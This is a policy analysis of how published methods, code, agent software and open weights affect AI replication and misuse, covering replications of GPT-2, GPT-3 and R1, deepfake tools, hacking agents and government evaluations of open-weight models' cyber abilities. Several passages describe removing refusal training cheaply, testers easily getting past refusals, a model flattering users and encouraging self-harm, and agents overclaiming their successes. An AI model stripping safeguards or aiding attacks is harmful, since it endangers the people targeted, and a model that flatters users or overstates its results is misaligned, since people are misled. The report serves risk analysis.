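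advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model writes 16 answers, 4 of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The formula subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Readers who have the formula don't need to invent a scoring rule, but they still need a starting model, problems, code and settings.

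Pseudocode gives a method's steps in order, so a programmer doesn't have to guess the sequence. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, describes a variant of GRPO in eleven numbered lines. The programmer still has to supply the inputs listed above those lines: an initial model, a way of scoring answers, a set of problems and the settings.

Publishing a model's full training settings saves others trial and error. DeepSeek added many of its settings in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In one comparison there, PPO, an older training procedure, did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics task when one coefficient was 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly caught up when it was 1.0. A reader who didn't know this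 might have abandoned PPO or paid for several runs to find out. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing every setting of a GPT-3-like model saves 8% of the computing cost of replicating it, with a range of 1% to 20%. On a $6 million project, 8% is about $480,000. The supplement also describes unsuccessful attempts, which helps readers avoid repeating them, but the savings are hard to estimate because nobody records the experiments they avoided.

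### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the 1.5 billion weights of its largest version, citing the risk of misuse. Students at two universities tried to rebuild that version the same year.

*OpenGPT-2* describes a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 made by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. OpenAI's paper gave little detail on how the company cleaned its training text, and OpenAI didn't answer the team's questions. The team collected web pages linked from popular Reddit posts, then removed Wikipedia, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. They later found that OpenAI's minimum was 40 tokens. Despite such differences, their copy predicted text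 about as well as the original on most test datasets.

They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, and hence that withholding the weights was futile. The result supports a narrower claim, because they relied on published material. Most of their code and settings came from Grover, a fake-news generator whose makers at the University of Washington had published the code for building it. The program that splits text into tokens came from OpenAI's release of smaller GPT-2 models. OpenAI's paper supplied the goal, the design and an outline of the dataset.

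In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, describes writing code that followed OpenAI's GPT-2 paper as closely as he could. He reports spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and using donated processors more powerful than OpenAI's. He had to guess how OpenAI joined texts together and how it changed the size of the weight adjustments during training. He also replaced the optimiser, the rule that sets those adjustments, because the original needed too much memory.

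His copy predicted text far worse than GPT-2. It scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on one standard test, where lower is better, and 109.47 against 8.63 on another. In *Addendum* he blames his training setup and settings, and guesses that the copy wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has under a tenth as many weights. He had let training text leak into his own tests, which hid the problem until OpenAI helped him find it.

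Two attempts at the same model, both with ample hardware, ended very differently. Working code and tested settings from a third party are the most likely reason, though two cases can't prove it. Matching the original on one score also doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes rebuilding the smallest GPT-2. Some copies beat the original at predicting unseen text but followed instructions less well after fine-tuning. Thomas mainly suspected that OpenAI had trained on far more text than theory now recommends.

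### GPT-3 and the price of training

Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was the first successful replication of GPT-3, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, the largest gap Rethink Priorities allowed for a replica. Its core team had 11 people, while GPT-3's had 25. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for OPT-175B cost $6 million including experiments, of which the final run took $1.7 million, compared with $49 million and $12 million for GPT-3.

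People trying to build a model like GPT-3 were held back mainly by a lack of processors, and then by a lack of engineers who had trained large models before. Missing details were not the obstacle, because OpenAI had published the design, the training process and the settings. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, saved about a month by copying GPT-3's settings but had not managed to match the model. Cottier was 85% confident that only companies with more than $10 million and their partners had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model in those two years.

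### DeepSeek-R1 and the weights underneath

Replications of R1's training method took weeks, because nearly all of them began with weights that somebody else had published.

The *DAPO* team applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their first run scored 30% on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics exam, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after training the same model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and worked out their own fixes. One was to replace questions that the model always answered correctly, because when all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. That change alone raised the score from 42% to 50%. The final model beat DeepSeek's with half the training steps, two months after the R1 paper.

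Both teams started from the same weights, so the gap between 30% and 47% is a fair measure of what the description left out. That includes the training problems, which DeepSeek had not disclosed either.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and it scored 43.3% on the same exam. At the price Willison (2024) records, $20 for 90 minutes on eight A100s, the whole run would have cost about $360. Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the published formula for GRPO, which divides each answer's effect by its length. They removed the division because it penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers.

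These costs exclude the starting model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1's reasoning training, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying language model. The stage that others copied therefore accounted for about 5% of the total. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 outside projects that used this kind of training. Fourteen of them built on weights from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the other was by Xiaomi, which had trained its own starting model.

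Much of the ability also came from the starting weights. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the starting models they tested, including DeepSeek's, sometimes produced text questioning their own work before any further training, a behavior many readers had credited to R1's training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families, and sometimes harmed them.

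*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, saying that the Qwen model had probably seen the test questions in its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to quirks of the training procedure, and the review describes the question as unresolved. Either way, a higher score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that the published method works. The *DAPO* comparison is more reliable because any contamination was the same on both sides.

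*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that the choice of problems also matters, because this training fails if they are badly matched to what the starting model can do. Some projects got around the missing data by fine-tuning on R1's answers. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes such a stage in Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's whole process in public. This method copies a model from its outputs, so it requires access to the model but hardly any description of it.

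| Copy | From the description | From elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown students' GPT-2 | Goal, design, outline of the dataset | Grover's code and settings; donated processors | Similar on most tests |
| Leahy's GPT-2 | Goal, design, some settings | Donated processors | Far worse |
| OPT-175B | Design, training process, settings | Meta's processors and engineers; public software | About 2% worse |
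| *DAPO* | Training formula, a score to aim at | Qwen weights; the team's own fixes and problems | 50%, against 47% |

### Why withheld details get out

Ovadya and Whittlestone name two difficulties for anyone who tries to limit harm by withholding research. One is the composition problem, in which two pieces of work that each seem harmless make something harmful together. The copy of GPT-2 made by Brown graduate students is an example. OpenAI had withheld the weights of its own model, the Grover team had published code to help people defend against fake news, and Google had lent processors to researchers. None of them released a full-sized GPT-2, but the students used the code and processors to build one and released it. They then published their dataset, which others used in their own work. In 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's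 *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

A developer that reviews only its own paper will miss such combinations, and some of the parts may not exist yet. Alibaba published its Qwen2.5 weights months before DeepSeek published a method that made them much better at mathematics. Ovadya and Whittlestone suspect that machine learning is especially prone to this problem, because a model trained for one purpose is easy to adapt to another.

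In the slow drip problem, research advances so gradually that nobody can say where it becomes dangerous. In *DAPO*, five changes raised the score from 30% to 50%, adding 6, 2, 3, 1 and 8 points. A reviewer asked to stop the dangerous change would have trouble choosing one, and could reasonably pass all five.

Rebuilding a model also gets cheaper while it is kept secret. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost a seventh as much as GPT-3's had two years earlier. Newer processors, which were up to six times as efficient, and better public software helped lower the cost. At that pace, work that would cost a paper's reader $5 million at publication would cost $1 million about 20 months later. The pace is very uncertain because it comes from a single pair of estimates, whose ranges allow anything from a twofold to a 22-fold fall. There is little doubt that costs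 fall, since Willison records that retraining the smallest GPT-2 cost $20 by 2024.

### Skill and computing power as barriers

Many people reply that most readers can't do harm with a paper because they lack the processors and the tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up in practice and rarely write down. Much of the evidence above supports this. Leahy had better hardware than OpenAI and failed. ByteDance, which had plenty of processors and know-how, fell 17 points short at its first attempt.

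Money can replace some of the skill. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that a group with $2 million for computing would need talent and equipment found only in the top three to seven laboratories to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, it could make more mistakes and still succeed with about four people who had two years' experience between them. Few criminal groups could have met either set of requirements.

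Most readers who can't rebuild a system from a paper need only wait for someone who can and who then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that a paper without code or tools often prompts further work that lowers the barriers. The *DAPO* team published its code, its problems and all its fixes, so the next reader didn't need the know-how whose absence had lowered the team's score by 20 points. Meta let approved researchers download OPT-175B, and Cottier put their number at hundreds to thousands, far more than could have trained it.

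Tacit knowledge and computing power are therefore good protection when readers must train a large model from scratch and nobody has released a comparable one, but not when a recipe like R1's can improve weights that anyone can download, at a cost of a few hundred dollars for a small model. It is less clear how far this helps attackers. These copies were all made by companies, academics or students, who had reasons to publicise their work. A criminal group would hide a successful copy, but would have little reason to make one if it could download a finished model. R1's method also works best where a program can check the answer, so it suits searching for software flaws better than writing persuasive scam messages.

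### What developers leave out, and their reasons

In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. He saw four incentives for this: keeping a technical lead, protecting commercial property, avoiding regulators' attention, and limiting both misuse and the bad publicity it brings. The last incentive is the only one related to safety, and it is also partly about publicity.

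OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Citing competition was a change from GPT-2, when the company had spoken of risk. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation, because both motives call for the same omissions.

DeepSeek published R1's weights but withheld the training data and, at first, many of the settings. Anyone who wanted to misuse R1 already had the working model, so withholding the rest can't have done much for safety. DeepSeek more likely wanted to protect its lead over competitors, and was perhaps also cautious about revealing where the data came from. In September 2025, after referees for *Nature* had asked for clarifications, the company supplied much of the missing detail but not the training data.

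Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of those referees, told Scientific American that outsiders will struggle to evaluate whether such systems pose risks unless developers share a large part of the process.

A developer can also delay a description instead of withholding it. According to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed Gopher's by nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks each delay slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

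## Source code and ready-made tools

Published code saves readers from writing the program a paper describes, but how much it helps depends on what the program does and what else they must supply.

### Four kinds of code

Published training code saves people from writing and debugging the program that trains a model. The Brown students who replicated GPT-2, for example, used Grover's code. Users still have to find data and pay for processors, so training code for a large model mainly helps well-funded groups that are short of experienced engineers.

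Inference code is useless without weights. Even when the weights are public, it may save little work, because free general-purpose programs already run most well-known models. It matters most for a model with an unusual design that those programs can't run.

A language model only produces text, but agent software lets it act through other programs. The software runs some of that text as commands, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is finished. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs describes OpenClaw, a popular open-source example, as able to complete tasks on its own initiative, connect to outside services and operate a computer's operating system. The user connects it to a hosted or downloaded model. Agent software saves programmers from having to link a model to each tool, and it saves operators from having to type each command.

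A packaged application also handles installation and settings. This adds little for programmers, who could have run the code anyway, but helps people with no technical skill a great deal. In the invented cost example, those people were the 800 attackers who could afford only the $100 tool.

### How face-swapping spread

People first swapped faces by hand in programs such as Photoshop. According to the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), researchers then published automatic methods, some using three-dimensional models of the face. Later a Reddit user published a neural network for the task, and online communities began to improve on it.

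*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) explains the design of FaceSwap, an open-source tool from 2017. The program trains on pictures of two people. A shared encoder learns to compress either face into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each person learns to turn the list back into that person's face. To make a fake, the program encodes a picture of the second person and decodes it with the first person's decoder, which produces the first person's face with the second person's expression and pose.

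Users needed training code because each new pair of faces required a new model. The code reached far more people than training code usually does, since the network was small enough to train on a home computer with a good graphics card.

DeepFaceLab began in 2018 as a modified copy of FaceSwap. *DeepFaceLab* (2020) says its developers wanted to make people aware of manipulated video and to supply high-quality fakes to researchers working on detection. It also promises photorealistic results "without painful tuning", which helps harassers as much as researchers. Another open-source tool offered ten versions of the method through a graphical interface. FakeApp, a desktop program, and Zao, a phone application from the Chinese company Momo, let people swap faces without handling any code.

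The evidence on misuse is patchy. In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that people were already using face-swapping tools to harass journalists, although even the version for non-technical users took considerable resources to weaponize. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* collected videos circulating online and found some made with FaceSwap, DeepFaceLab, FakeApp and Zao, which are all shared tools or finished applications.

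By 2025, a search for "deepfake" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, returned about 7,200 projects, most of them tools for sexual content, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025). DeepFaceLab was the most popular program for making sexual images of people without their consent, and 17,200 users had bookmarked it. FaceSwap's developers forbid sexual content, but nothing in the program prevents it. The largest website for sexual deepfake videos had over a billion views between 2016 and 2023.

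These figures are evidence that misuse became large, but not of how much each step added. Views measure the size of the audience, not the number of people making videos or victims, and the count starts before FaceSwap existed. The Telegram bot that produced over 100,000 images is better evidence about packaged applications, because that abuse can be traced to one easy-to-use tool.

Unlike face-swapping, Face2Face still had no easy-to-use product in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed to competition for the engineers who could have built one. The contrast suggests that a published method can go unused by attackers until somebody writes the software. But demand for the two techniques also differed. Face-swapping could put a chosen person into existing pornography, which gave volunteers a reason to write and improve the tools. Face2Face changed a person's expressions, which was less useful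 for that purpose. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of shared code from the effect of demand.

### Misuse of open agent software

Much of the documented misuse of open agent software involves tools for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. HexStrike AI connects AI models to more than 150 existing security tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were trying to use it against recently disclosed flaws soon after its release. The security company Straiker warned that Villager, a similar tool, had reached about 10,000 downloads in two months, though download counts don't show who used it or for what.

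In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described APT31, a hacking group based in China, trying out HexStrike while using Google's Gemini model to plan tests against particular American targets. Google had not yet seen any government-backed group gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. The May edition described a suspected China-linked attacker using HexStrike and another agent tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools automatically searched for weaknesses and checked what they found.

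Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers had targeted government agencies in July 2026 using both manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to the Reuters report *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The Israeli company Dream said it had recovered the agents' files and found that the attackers had compromised at least 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so Dream is the only source for those numbers. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at another company, told Reuters that a capable human operator had still chosen the targets and set the objective.

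Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented an operator in China who attacked some systems with an agent and others by hand. The operator ran the free software Hermes Agent with a model from DeepSeek. The agent found vulnerable systems without help, but its attacks failed because of how the targets were configured. The operator's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent also exposed the operation by accidentally putting the operator's files on a public server. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

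Hermes Agent had no safeguards of its own. The operator had also tried models from American companies, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems refused requests that broke its rules and that it disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The developer of open agent software can't refuse requests or disable accounts after publishing it, so any remaining check has to come from the model's supplier.

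Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* compares the attackers in the Taiwan and Unit 42 cases with a third attacker. The three had no known connection but reached similar levels of capability, which Tenable attributes to the free tools they used. Their techniques were familiar, and the main change was speed. Tenable, Straiker and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Google says concrete intelligence on what real attackers are building with agents is still limited.

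### Findings published without code

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training code and largest weights because it feared people would mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the makers of Grover, whose code the Brown students used to get around this restriction, thought malicious groups could easily build such a model themselves. Even so, the Grover team at first sent its larger weights only to researchers who asked, then released them to everyone several months later. Gokaslan, one of the students, objected that OpenAI's delay was too long, noting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

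Another team withheld its prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions. OpenAI asked them not to publish the prompts, and they offered to share them only on request. Withholding the prompts kept a working tool from people who couldn't write one, but it hindered programmers less, because the paper described the agent's parts and the whole program was only 91 lines long. HexStrike, a separate project that appeared the following year, gave anyone a much larger set of tools for similar work.

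### AI systems that write the missing code

Withholding code limits misuse only as long as the code is hard to write. AI systems can now write programs from a description, though in tests so far they often fail. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% at replicating a subset of machine-learning papers, while human experts scored 41%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average of 34% for its own system on PaperBench, a test in which agents try to rebuild 20 papers from scratch and receive partial credit.

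*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one chosen result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. Where researchers had released code, data and weights, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate fell to 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing allowance, so lack of computing power wasn't the cause. The most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

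The papers without code may also have been harder in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect. *From Reproduction to Replication* avoids this problem by deleting functions from the code of the same papers, and also found that success fell quickly as more functions were deleted.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested newer and stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The agents received the paper and the scientific software but no reference code. The best agent fully reproduced the results of 13 tasks, and every agent failed on 71. Agents did better with simpler programs. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the statistical analyses in 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated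 effects had the same sign, positive or negative, as the originals.

An attacker may not need a program that passes these tests. A voice cloner that falls slightly short of its paper's score would fail a strict test but can still fool someone on the phone. The attempts by Salunkhe and colleagues cost about $12 each, so an attacker could pay for many. But an attacker with no technical skill would have trouble telling which attempts had worked. The agents in that study claimed success 128 times, and a separate model that audited the evidence confirmed 73 reproductions.

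AI coding also makes published code more useful. In at least 58 of the 73 confirmed successes, the agents ran the original researchers' program, doing the installation and debugging that used to require a programmer. Published code can therefore help people with less skill than it once required. Since AI has made it easier both to work from a paper alone and to run its published code, the code may still be more useful than the paper alone.

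The gap is smallest for agent software, which mostly connects existing programs and needs no training run. In a campaign that Google investigated, attackers built a system of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* describes another attacker who broke into about 600 firewalls with the help of commercial AI services, though Amazon considered the attacker unsophisticated. Many of that attacker's scripts looked AI-written, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*. The attacker also used older open-source hacking tools and moved on from well-defended targets.

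## Trained weights

A person who downloads a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, cost about $6.3 million in all. The person pays only for running the model and for any further training.

Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the "3-trillion-parameter class", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At one byte each, 3 trillion parameters (here, the weights) take up 3 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 38 Nvidia H100 processors. Those processors would cost $950,000 at $25,000 each.

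An attacker can rent the hardware instead. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had K3.1 Pro attack simulated company networks. Each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking*. A cloud company could close the attacker's account, but companies that rent out bare processors don't normally read what their customers' models write. An attacker whose model fits on a home computer doesn't need a cloud company.

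### What the developer can no longer do

The developer of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, ban users, correct faults and withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. These options depend on controlling access to the model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes them as permanently lost once the weights are public.

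*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but an attacker who found the fault useful would have kept the old one, because OpenAI could not have changed or deleted the copies people already had.

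Taking a model off the main download sites would still have some effect. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece, argues that users depend on platforms such as Hugging Face for the weights, or on American cloud companies to run them, and that a US ban could apply to both. It predicts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them, but accepts that US law can't easily reach facilities abroad. A ban would therefore make a model harder to get for people who don't yet have it, but would do little about an attacker who had already saved a copy or knew someone who had. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes, as those of Meta's LLaMA did when they leaked in 2023.

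Hosted models aren't secure either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 advanced systems, and the institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tried to break. But for some kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released only six months apart. A company that improves its safeguards can apply the change to every user of its hosted service at once. Copies of the weights that people have already downloaded keep the old safeguards, unless users remove them.

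### Removing the built-in safeguards

Some developers publish filters with the weights to block harmful requests and answers. Anyone running the model can switch these filters off. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is harder to remove because it changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it.

The best-known figure for the cost of removing a model's safeguards is under $200, for Llama 2-Chat 13B in 2023. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), adds that the model kept its performance. The cost would be higher for a much larger model, but most attackers needn't pay it, since people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems*, think that enough fine-tuning can undo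 any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make it expensive.

Outsiders can also add abilities that the developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, a model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, and researchers use them in gene therapy, so the fine-tuning may have had no harmful purpose. But the center concluded that a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

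An attacker would hardly need to remove the safeguards from several recent models. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort. Two later models from Moonshot showed no effective resistance in similar tests.

### The gap in hacking ability

The loss of control matters more when the published model is more capable. AISI therefore estimates how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and it first made such an estimate public in a July 2026 study. It tested V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. For each one, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

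Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks. Each tests a particular skill, such as exploiting a software flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking encryption. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need:

- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security;
- 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years' experience;
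- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten.

Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. The one it reports in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, a result similar to that of the older Opus 4.5.

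| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The old and new ranges also overlap slightly, and the new one is based on just two models, so the evidence that the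 gap has narrowed is only suggestive.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro doesn't get as far. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. All these figures use the developers' own prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

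The simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones because no staff or software worked to stop the attack, models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, and each attack began with the model inside the network. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI gave the network results less weight than those from the 70 tasks because it had fewer networks to test on.

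The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. A determined attacker might make that effort. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

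### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

As part of that jump, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

An open-weight model did it about three months later. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the network once in 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed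 it to and gave it initial access.

They also tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack, and K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern. K3 could keep a long attack going where GLM-5.2 had usually stopped early, but it had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

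In these tests, the American models had some safeguards switched off, since the aim was to measure ability. The public gets them with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the practical difference is therefore smaller than the gap between 17 steps and 28.5. AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary, and it leaves out the 70 narrow tasks, so it doesn't update the estimate of 4 to 7 months.

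AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) provided a better measurement of the gap. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the best closed models of June. K3.1 Pro was therefore four months behind at its release and five months behind when its weights were published, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

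AISI ran this comparison on three new networks with basic protections such as antivirus software, which answers part of the criticism of the older network. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

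K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had said in October that it reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before publication, and the original version may well have been stronger. Even so, the published version matched a model that Anthropic keeps under tight restrictions.

### What the lag is worth to defenders

When a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software, its developer can let defenders use it while monitoring or blocking attackers. This gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, in which they can find and fix flaws before an equally capable open-weight model exposes them. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers see the same advantage for companies that use closed models to patch their systems.

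The time defenders gain depends on more than the lag between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) separates that lag from the time attackers take to switch to a new model and the time both sides take to put a capability to use. Suppose a closed model appears in January and an equally capable open-weight model in June. A hospital gets access to the closed model in March and needs until July to find and fix the flaws in its own systems. If a gang can use the open-weight model at once, the hospital is exposed for a month. If the gang needs until August to set it up, the hospital is ready in time, even though the lag between releases is still five months.

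Restricting a closed model to a few partners gives everybody else less time to prepare, and a rival's release can also shorten that time. Axios reported in May 2026 that the head start promised to defenders with Mythos was disappearing faster than expected because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. But OpenAI could still monitor and ban users of GPT-5.5, so releasing that model didn't remove the protections the way publishing weights would.

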